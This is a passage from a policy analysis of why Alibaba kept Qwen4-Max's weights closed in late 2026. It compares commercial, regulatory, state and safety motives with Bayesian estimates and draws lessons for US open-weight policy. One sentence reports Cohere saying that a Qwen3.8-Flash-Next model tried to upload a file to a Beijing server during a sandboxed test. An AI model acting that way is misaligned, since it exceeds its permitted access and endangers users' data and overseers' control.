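Labs and governments would want to hide different things. A lab that stopped publishing weights to make more money might prefer to look responsible. If the government had ordered a lab to stop, the lab might prefer to look greedy, because foreign customers are more likely to forgive greed than following government orders. Beijing might also want foreigners to believe that it had a model too powerful to publish, and it could easily encourage that belief by withholding an ordinary model and saying nothing.

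But suspicion can go too far. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed Moscow a genuine British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Moscow did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the agent's information was too good and might be a trap. Beria's caution was not absurd, since a single document is fairly easy to fabricate. Faking the disappearance of fission papers from journals in several countries would have been much harder.

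It is sensible to look for independent confirmation. If Alibaba said it was waiting for an export licence, its later statements would add little. It would help if a cloud company that wanted to host the model said the same, or if another lab obtained a licence for a similar model.

### Mixed motives and closing early

Bayes' rule gives misleading results if an analyst treats the four explanations as exclusive when two of them are true. A lab can stop publishing weights mainly for money and also worry about misuse. Strong evidence of a commercial motive makes other motives less necessary to explain the decision, but it doesn't show that they are absent. It is better to compare explanations that specify whether one cause acted alone or several were present, such as "money alone", "a rule alone" and "either would have been enough".

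Each combination of reasons leads to a different prediction about what a lab will do when one of them goes away. If a lab withholds its weights to make money but cites safety, it should keep withholding them after outside testers find the model harmless. If it then publishes the weights, safety may have mattered. China's return to the Top500 list of supercomputers was similarly informative because it came after the country had a leading machine that used domestic chips.

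Anticipatory compliance is harder to detect. A lab may stop publishing weights early to avoid breaking a rule that doesn't exist yet, or to avoid annoying the officials who are writing it. Regulation therefore can't be ruled out just because the lab stopped before the rule existed. But if stopping within a year of any rule counts as evidence of regulation, the explanation can't be disproved, so it needs to make predictions that the other explanations don't.

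If labs are responding to a proposed rule, we would expect them to stop publishing weights only after they learn of it. Which models they withhold should depend more on the proposal's details, such as the size threshold in the draft export controls, than on the models' commercial value. They should also resume publishing if the final rule is mild.

Announcement 48 exempts technology that is already public, which gives labs a reason to publish their weights while they still can. A lab that stops publishing while it is still allowed to is passing up that exemption. It may be trying to please officials, or it may not have wanted to publish anyway.

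The final catalogue will offer a partial test. If it keeps automatic licences for open releases and a lab then publishes a flagship model it had held back since the draft, uncertainty about the rules was probably an important reason for the delay. If the lab keeps the model closed after others receive their licences, it must have some other reason, unless officials privately told it something they did not tell the others.

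## Which explanation fits Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, one month after the Ministry of Commerce proposed its export controls, and kept the weights private. A commercial motive fits this best, mainly because Moonshot had published a larger model under the same rules less than two weeks earlier. An analyst's confidence in this explanation should depend largely on how clear those rules were to the companies.

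### What Alibaba launched

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them for each token. A separate component, which stores common short sequences of tokens, has another 328 billion, according to 박 (2026) in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed post on a Korean programmers' forum. With or without that component, the model is above the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Nobody outside Alibaba can calculate whether it also reaches the threshold for training operations, because the company's chart of the training run shows progress in per cent rather than tokens. It probably doesn't, since a model with 71 billion active parameters would need about 235 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

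*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that a limited preview opened on 11 November and general sales began on 16 November, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Sales began one day after the comment period on the draft closed, but the timing probably means nothing, because no rule changed at the deadline and the preview had already started. *Qwen4-Max Released* (TecAdmin, 2026) lists API regions in Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Virginia, so Americans can rent the model from a region in their own country.

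Alibaba gave no reason for keeping Qwen4-Max's weights private. When it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, it said the weights would follow the next week, The Decoder reported. The launch post for Qwen4-Max doesn't mention the flagship's weights, 박 notes, and ends with a promise to publish smaller models of the same generation. Alibaba published the first of these, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 4 December (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Hugging Face published a post about it the same day (merve and Yakefu, *Welcome Qwen 4*, 2026). By then there was no sign that Alibaba would release the flagship's weights.

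Reports disagreed about whether keeping Qwen4-Max closed was a change for Alibaba. The summary of Stan's article contrasts the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if those had been open, while TecAdmin writes that it continues the pattern of earlier Max models, as if those had all been closed. Both are partly right, because the launch reversed what Alibaba did in August but returned to its practice before then.

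### What Alibaba gains by closing it

Keeping the design secret might be one commercial reason for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights, but it can't have been the main one, because the small model published in December uses the same new architecture, according to TechNode. Releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max gave away few new methods, since that model was an enlarged version of Qwen3.5, an architecture Alibaba had already published in smaller models. For Qwen4-Max, the company redesigned three parts of the network, including the attention mechanism, which determines how the model draws on earlier text. Competitors could learn a lot from the weights and the code that runs them.

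The cost of running the model is a more plausible explanation. Alibaba says the average cost per task on an internal test of office tasks fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. A cloud company with the weights could run the model about as cheaply as Alibaba does and undercut it. Ordinary developers would gain much less, because the model needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory even at four bits per weight. Alibaba also has a lot of computing capacity to sell, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times.

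Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max to earn more, even though it cut its prices. It charges 25% less for both input and output tokens than it did in August for Qwen3.8-Max, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. But the number of active parameters also fell by 25%, from 95 billion to 71 billion, which reduced the computing needed for each token by roughly the same share. Alibaba may therefore have kept its margin.

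The commercial explanation has a weak point. If competition from Kimi K3 led Alibaba to publish in August, the open release of K3.1 Pro should have led it to publish again in November. Perhaps Alibaba thought it could now compete on price, because Moonshot charged $10 per million output tokens, more than twice Alibaba's price. Or perhaps the August release earned too little in licence fees. There is little public evidence for the first suggestion and none for the second.

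### The same rules, a different decision

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared, when the interim registration requirement was already in force. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. Moonshot had promised them by the 4th, and the difference may just be due to time zones.

| | Qwen4-Max | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
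| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in a separate component | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 71 billion | About 104 billion |
| API price per million tokens, input and output | $1.50 and $4.50 | $2 and $10 |
| Attack data in training | Filtered out | Filtered out |
| DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 67.2 |
| Weights | Not published | Published |

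(The test scores come from Alibaba's charts, and nobody independent has verified them.)

It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the export of K3.1 Pro's weights. In October the business site Inc. Russia (2026) wrote that nobody knew whether the requirement would cover them. TechNode did not mention registration when the weights came out, and neither did IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The October report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered predates K3.1 Pro's launch. Because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence open to foreigners, Moonshot probably had to register and probably did. If so, registration delayed the release very little, because the weights came out about 12 days after the launch, compared with 11 days for K3 in July, when registration was not required.

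The best argument against the regulatory explanation is that a rule that stopped Alibaba should also have stopped Moonshot, or at least delayed it. But the two companies were in somewhat different positions. Moonshot had built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and replacing only some of its attention layers. K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot could argue that most of what it was exporting was already in the public domain. Qwen4-Max had a new architecture, and the draft catalogue lists the architecture of large models among the core technologies it would control. Alibaba's lawyers might therefore have advised waiting for the final catalogue even if Moonshot's lawyers saw no problem.

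Alibaba's foreign cloud regions count against this explanation. If the model runs on Alibaba's servers in Virginia, the weights have already left China, and the draft would require a licence for that as well as for publication. A company worried about exporting the weights would more likely have served Americans from Beijing. However, a regional address doesn't prove that the weights are in that region, since it may forward requests to servers elsewhere.

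The model's availability in foreign regions is even harder to reconcile with state direction. Anyone with a payment card can use it, in China or abroad, so the state has not restricted who can use it. Beijing might object only to foreigners holding the weights, but that would not easily explain why it let Moonshot publish the weights of a bigger model that does better on at least one demanding test.

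### Was it too dangerous to publish?

Alibaba says it filtered out attack data, kept data for finding and fixing flaws, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It announced these measures at the launch but did not give safety as a reason for withholding the weights. A company that wanted credit for caution would probably have done so.

The Terminal-Bench result also weakens the danger explanation, but less than the 19-point gap suggests. The test measures how well a model completes realistic tasks by typing commands on a computer, which attackers do a lot. Qwen4-Max is much worse at this than K3.1 Pro, which anybody can download, so danger seems an unlikely reason to withhold it. Moonshot AI reports 65.7 for K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's chart has 67.2, so the gap is large with either score.

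But Terminal-Bench doesn't measure attack ability. In the scores Moonshot published, which IT之家 reproduces, K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench by 65.7 to 58.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scores 100 and K3.1 Pro 74.7. Qwen4-Max could likewise be mediocre at terminal tasks and very good at writing exploits. An ExploitBench score for Qwen4-Max would be better evidence of its attack ability than any coding test. If it scored below 74.7, an attacker would gain little from its weights that K3.1 Pro didn't already provide.

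The danger might also lie outside computing. According to Mint, Alibaba says that in a 48-hour research session the model found a molecule that could cool future chips, and that experiments verified it. A developer could reasonably worry more about a model that is good at chemistry than one that is good at Linux, and the comparison with K3.1 Pro is weak evidence about chemistry. But Alibaba offers new accounts in Singapore a million free tokens, which would be odd if it feared the model, even though it can monitor what those users ask.

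A recent embarrassment over one of Alibaba's open models seems unlikely to explain why it closed Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Outsiders can test open models more freely, so the incident might have made Alibaba reluctant to publish another. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next belonged to the Flash line of small models, and Alibaba published another small model in December. If the incident had changed its policy, Alibaba would likely have closed its small models first.

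### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule can combine these considerations. The figures below are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones. The closure itself is not among the observations because it is about equally likely under each explanation.

The first analyst starts with a probability of 0.60 for a commercial motive, 0.20 for regulation, 0.05 for state direction and 0.15 for danger, meaning the developers' own safety concerns. The commercial figure is high because Alibaba has a history of closed flagships, so the analyst can't count that history again as evidence. The analyst then asks how probable each of three observations would be under each explanation.

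| | Commercial | Regulatory | State direction | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Moonshot publishes a comparable model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Alibaba sells API access abroad | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba opens smaller Qwen4 models | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product of the column | 0.3078 | 0.0256 | 0.0006 | 0.0252 |
| Updated probability | 86% | 7% | 0.2% | 7% |

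If Alibaba closed its model for money, the analyst puts the probability of Moonshot's release at 0.6, because Moonshot was free to decide otherwise and had just published K3. The figure is no higher because an open rival makes exclusivity less valuable. The release is much less likely if a rule applies to every lab, and less likely still if the state is holding back frontier models. If Alibaba closed its model because of danger, the analyst chooses 0.3. Moonshot might have been less cautious than Alibaba, but the two had similar models and both had filtered out attack data.

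The analyst multiplies the numbers in each column, then divides each product by the sum of all four products, 0.3592. The commercial explanation's updated probability is 0.3078 / 0.3592, or about 86%.

A more suspicious analyst might start with probabilities of 0.2 for a commercial motive, 0.3 for regulation, 0.4 for state direction and 0.1 for danger. A commercial figure that low is hard to justify for Alibaba, but many people in Washington would probably start near it. With the same likelihoods, this analyst ends at 63% commercial, 24% regulatory, 3% state direction and 10% danger. The two analysts started with different favourites, but both now rank the commercial motive first and consider state direction, as the table describes it, unlikely.

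### How fragile is the result?

By the table's estimates, the three observations are about 43 times as probable under a commercial motive as under state direction, and all three contribute to that ratio. They are only about 4 times as probable under a commercial motive as under regulation, and Moonshot's release accounts for a factor of 3. The case against the regulatory explanation therefore depends almost entirely on one estimate, the 0.2 probability that a rival would publish its weights under the same rule.

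That figure assumes companies read the rule the same way. If the rule was so unsettled that one lab might wait while another went ahead, Moonshot's release would be much less surprising, and 0.5 would be a fairer figure.

| | Commercial | Regulatory | State direction | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First analyst, clear rule | 86% | 7% | 0.2% | 7% |
| First analyst, unsettled rule | 77% | 16% | 0.2% | 6% |
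| Suspicious analyst, clear rule | 63% | 24% | 3% | 10% |
| Suspicious analyst, unsettled rule | 47% | 44% | 2% | 8% |

When the rule is unsettled, the suspicious analyst can no longer tell whether money or regulation better explains the closed release. The higher figure is worth taking seriously because the final catalogue was still missing in November 2026. However, two facts that aren't in the table count somewhat against regulation: Alibaba has foreign regions, and it has said nothing about licensing.

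The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent given each explanation, which is probably wrong. A government that lets Alibaba rent its flagship to Americans would probably not stop it from publishing a model small enough to run on a laptop, so once the analyst has counted the foreign API, the smaller models should add little evidence against state direction. Raising their likelihood under state direction from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the suspicious analyst's probability of state direction, with a clear rule, from 3% to about 6%, so the double counting exaggerated the case against state direction, but the case still holds without it.

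A larger problem is that the category "state direction" is too broad. Its low likelihoods fit a state that reserves a model or keeps it from foreigners, but not an official who quietly asks Alibaba alone not to publish one file and changes nothing else. Such a request would produce the same three observations as a commercial closure, so it should have the same likelihoods. If the suspicious analyst assigns a tenth of state direction's 0.4 prior to a quiet request, state direction ends at about 14% instead of 3%. If the analyst assigns half, the quiet request and the commercial motive both start at 0.2 and end at about 39% each, because the observations in the table can't distinguish them.

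The calculation can't rule out a quiet request, and the 0.2% in the first table applies only to the kinds of state direction that would have left visible effects. But this doesn't make a quiet request likely. There is no positive evidence of one, and Alibaba had behaved the same way for most of the period since January 2025.

The near tie between the commercial and regulatory explanations should be easier to break. Suppose the final catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases. Suppose also that the probability of Alibaba then publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max within three months is 0.7 if the unsettled rule had held it back, and 0.2 if it was protecting revenue. The suspicious analyst's nearly even odds would become about 3 to 1 in favour of regulation if the weights appeared, and about 3 to 1 in favour of the commercial motive if they didn't.

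## What would each explanation imply for US policy on open weights?

Of the four explanations, only the developers' own safety concerns would give American labs a reason to withhold weights too, and only if American models posed the same danger. A closure for commercial reasons wouldn't be evidence that open weights are dangerous, though it might leave American companies short of good downloadable models. If a regulation caused the closure, its text would matter more to US policy than the closure. State direction would make American dependence on Chinese models more worrying, but wouldn't by itself be a reason for American labs to stop publishing.

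### Where American policy stands

The Trump administration supports American open models mainly by leaving them alone. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the resulting framework is voluntary and covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, so American open-weight models are exempt. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that open models may still face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

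An exemption is not much of a strategy. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Its Office of Science and Technology Policy still had an AI plan to deliver at that point. House Republicans recommended in a November report that the United States build its own open-weight ecosystem, which Uren considers the report's best idea. They also recommended chip controls and action against distillation.

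Officials are much more hostile to Chinese models, but they have imposed few restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation. The US relied instead on procurement bans, technical defences and domestic competition. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and OSTP are also discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models.

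The best-known critics have different complaints:

- Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, accused China in April of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale".
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of theft through distillation.
- John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the disclosure idea and said that risks remain even when American firms run the models themselves.

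The government has used Chinese AI too. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Reuters wrote that US officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. But according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 1 December that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged trade-secret theft. If that is true, Washington has gone further than Reuters described, though over alleged theft rather than open weights.

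Most of these complaints would still apply if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights. A lab could still be distilling American models, and companies could still depend on its API.

### If Beijing thinks they are dangerous, should American labs close?

If the Chinese labs stop publishing, someone in Congress might argue that the models must be too dangerous to release, so American labs should stop as well. Officials already use some of this language. On 20 November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He concluded, however, that American labs should stay ahead.

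The argument fails if the developers closed their models for a reason other than danger. The illustrative estimates give a 6% to 10% chance that danger explains the closure of Qwen4-Max. Tencent's Hy4 could provide better support for the argument if the company's promised safety report described serious problems and Tencent then decided not to publish the weights.

The Chinese judgment also has to be informed. A developer can run tests on its own model that nobody else can, so it may well know something outsiders don't. But American labs have stronger closed models and usually encounter new abilities first. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview four months before Z.ai published a model with roughly similar hacking ability. A Chinese closure would therefore rarely be Washington's first warning, unless the model was unusually good in an area where American models were weaker, such as a branch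 of chemistry.

Even well-informed developers disagree about how much risk to accept, as Anthropic and Z.ai did, so the test results behind a decision to withhold a model's weights would be much more useful to American officials than the decision itself.

Finally, the danger has to apply to the models that American labs might publish. Reuters lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as American open-weight models. The danger applies only if such a model would give attackers something they can't already download. Kimi K3.1 Pro will stay in circulation whatever Moonshot does next, so a weaker American model would add little. This premise would be much more plausible if an American lab wanted to publish a model as capable as a Chinese flagship that had really been withheld because of danger.

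Thorbecke offers two general replies to fears about open models: attackers would need immense computing resources to use the largest ones, and openness lets more people find flaws. The first seems weak, since AISI's long attack simulation cost only $1.19 per run with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The second is better, but people have to fix the flaws as well as find them.

If all three premises held, the obvious response would be to test the strongest American open models before publication. The current framework exempts them, which is odd because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not a published one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled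 both models worldwide.

Testing would slow some releases, but requiring it only above a capability threshold could exempt most of them. The case for testing also doesn't depend on why Alibaba closed a model.

### Would American openness only help a rival?

Someone who thinks Beijing now treats Chinese models as a matter of national security might argue that American labs are giving away technology and getting nothing back. This argument depends on evidence that the Chinese state is behind the closures, and there is little such evidence for Qwen4-Max. It also assumes that Chinese labs gain a lot from American weights.

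A Chinese lab could run an American open model, train it further, study its design or distil it. Distillation works better with the weights than through an API, which usually shows only the model's output text. With the weights, the lab can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and it can generate as much training text as its chips allow without the American developer noticing.

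How much this helps depends on how good the American model is. The best American models are closed, and Chinese labs already publish very strong models, so they probably have little to learn from a weaker American one. If Kratsios is right, they have also been learning from the closed American models through APIs, but that may become harder. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced safeguards that stop users from altering conversation history, to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If such defences work, open American models will become more attractive as substitutes, and this premise will get stronger.

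The Chinese military could also benefit from American open weights, since it can download them as easily as Chinese ones. But that was already true when Chinese labs were publishing, so a halt would not create the problem.

If the Chinese state directed labs to stop publishing weights, that could be a reason for the United States to publish more. American companies, universities and allied governments would use American open models, as well as Chinese labs. And if Beijing was withholding weights to gain leverage over countries that depend on them, American releases would reduce that leverage by giving those countries an alternative. State direction would favour withholding American weights mainly if an American lab planned to publish a model clearly better than what Chinese labs already had.

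### The room a Chinese retreat would leave

Supporters of open weights can reply that American labs could win customers if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House report. That figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. Thorbecke cites a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who estimates that, of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models.

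Allied countries would need replacements too. Rakuten, a Japanese developer with government support, relies on Chinese weights. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Abeja, another such developer, built its model on Qwen. If the weights of the next Qwen flagship aren't published, these developers may prefer an American model they can run themselves to an API controlled from the United States or China.

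This reply is attractive because it works under most explanations. The customers would need a new supplier whether Alibaba had closed its models to make money, to comply with a rule or to follow state instructions. The reply is weaker only if Chinese developers had stopped publishing because they thought their models too dangerous, since filling the gap would then mean publishing the same kind of model.

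However, the gap might be small. Alibaba still publishes small Qwen models, which account for most downloads, and its older flagships remain available. Cloud companies could also undercut American labs that publish their weights, the same problem that led Alibaba to close its newer flagships. Meta published Muse Glimmer but kept its flagship, Muse Spark, closed. Nvidia has a better reason to publish, because people who run open models need chips. Labs that mainly sell API access might welcome a Chinese retreat more for reducing cheap competition than for giving them a chance to publish.

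A retreat by Chinese labs would create demand for other open models, but someone would still have to pay for them. Government funding or purchasing could help, and would be useful even if Chinese labs kept publishing.

### What a mistake would cost

| Error | Likely response | Main costs | Can Washington undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treating a commercial closure as securitization | Restrict American open releases or Chinese APIs | American firms and allies lose models they could run themselves, and American labs lose users | Yes, but developers who have moved elsewhere may not return |
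| Missing a real securitization | Keep publishing and relying on Chinese models as before | Beijing can cut off new models when it chooses, and rivals can use strong American weights | Partly, because nobody can recall published weights |

The second error is harder to reverse, which is a good reason to be careful with any single release that is much more capable than the models anyone can already download. It is a weaker reason to halt all releases, because open models fall behind within months and American labs could lose most of their users during a long pause.

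A simple calculation shows how bad the second error would have to be to justify acting on suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that the closure really is securitization. Restricting American releases makes sense only if

cost of missing it / cost of a false alarm > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The suspicious analyst put the probability of state direction at about 3% for Qwen4-Max, assuming a clear rule. If that figure is a rough stand-in for *p*, missing a real case would have to be about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify restrictions. If the analyst allows for a quiet request and arrives at 14%, the ratio falls to about 6. At 40%, it is only 1.5, but that estimate requires giving a quiet request half of an already high prior. The calculation assumes that restrictions would prevent the whole loss, which overstates their benefit because withholding American weights would not secure the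 supply of Chinese ones.

Companies can reduce some of these risks without knowing Beijing's motives. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted and checks model files with cryptographic hashes, which show whether a file has changed. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all open-source and run by approved American providers. These precautions help protect against tampering and data leaks but don't guarantee access to future models.

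### What Washington could learn on its own

American evaluators can test a closed Chinese model through its API as soon as it goes on sale. At Qwen4-Max's launch prices, a test that used 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $180. CAISI already tests Chinese models, and a high score for hacking or biology would make the danger explanation more plausible. A low score would count against it, but less strongly, because evaluators lose several things when they have only API access:

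- They can't train the model further, so they can't measure how easily someone could remove its refusals or restore abilities the developer had filtered out.
- They can't easily separate the model from the filters around it. A refusal may come from a program that screens requests, in which case the model may be more capable than its score suggests.
- They can't be sure they are testing the same model each time. The provider can change it overnight or give some accounts a different version, and nobody can repeat the test after the model is retired.
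- They can't examine the calculations inside the model, which might reveal behaviour that ordinary questions don't trigger.
- The provider can read the questions. A government can't safely use secret software flaws or classified biology in a test that runs on Alibaba's servers.

API tests can't measure what an attacker could do with a model's weights, and this limitation matters most for judging a decision to withhold them. Evaluators could partly make up for it by testing smaller open models from the same family. Qwen4-35B-A3B shares Qwen4-Max's architecture, so experiments on it might show how well Alibaba's filtering survives further training, though a larger model could behave differently.

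Officials could also read prospectuses and annual reports for the signs of revenue, licensing or unusual state rights described earlier. Licence decisions would be more informative, but the Chinese government may not publish them. Companies that make deals with the labs would know more. The House committees, which collected documents, written submissions and briefings from three American companies for their report, could ask cloud companies whether a Chinese lab had refused to supply weights, what reason it gave, and whether it mentioned a licence.

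Although officials mean the proposed disclosure rule to discourage use of Chinese models, it could also help the US government estimate how many companies depend on them. But firms might drop the models to avoid embarrassment, or use them through suppliers that don't have to disclose anything.

### Asking Beijing

In September the American and Chinese governments held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks, at a round in New York led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng (CCTV, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

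It is unclear whether the next meeting of the US–China AI dialogue took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave its date as 27 November, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

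The incident channel is probably the wrong place to ask about weights. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that the channel's value depends on who answers and what counts as an incident. A stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion might count, but a company's decision not to publish its weights probably wouldn't.

The dialogue is more suitable. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* expected the November meeting to discuss how to grade AI risks and which incidents each side must report. Bessent expected the two governments to share their practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. American officials could then ask which tests a Chinese lab must pass, and whether the requirements are stricter if it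 publishes the weights.

American officials would learn more from questions whose answers outsiders can check than from asking whether Chinese officials ordered Alibaba to close Qwen4-Max, which Beijing would probably deny either way. They could ask which rankings count towards the draft's top-ten condition, whether the final catalogue will keep automatic licences, and how many open releases have or have not received one. If Beijing said it had approved every application and several labs then said they were still waiting, at least one of the accounts would be wrong.

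Beijing would presumably want answers in return, perhaps about the June order that led Anthropic to disable its models. Explaining a licensing rule requires much less trust than an arms control treaty for AI, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the final catalogue hasn't been published by then, American officials could ask about its wording before it takes effect.
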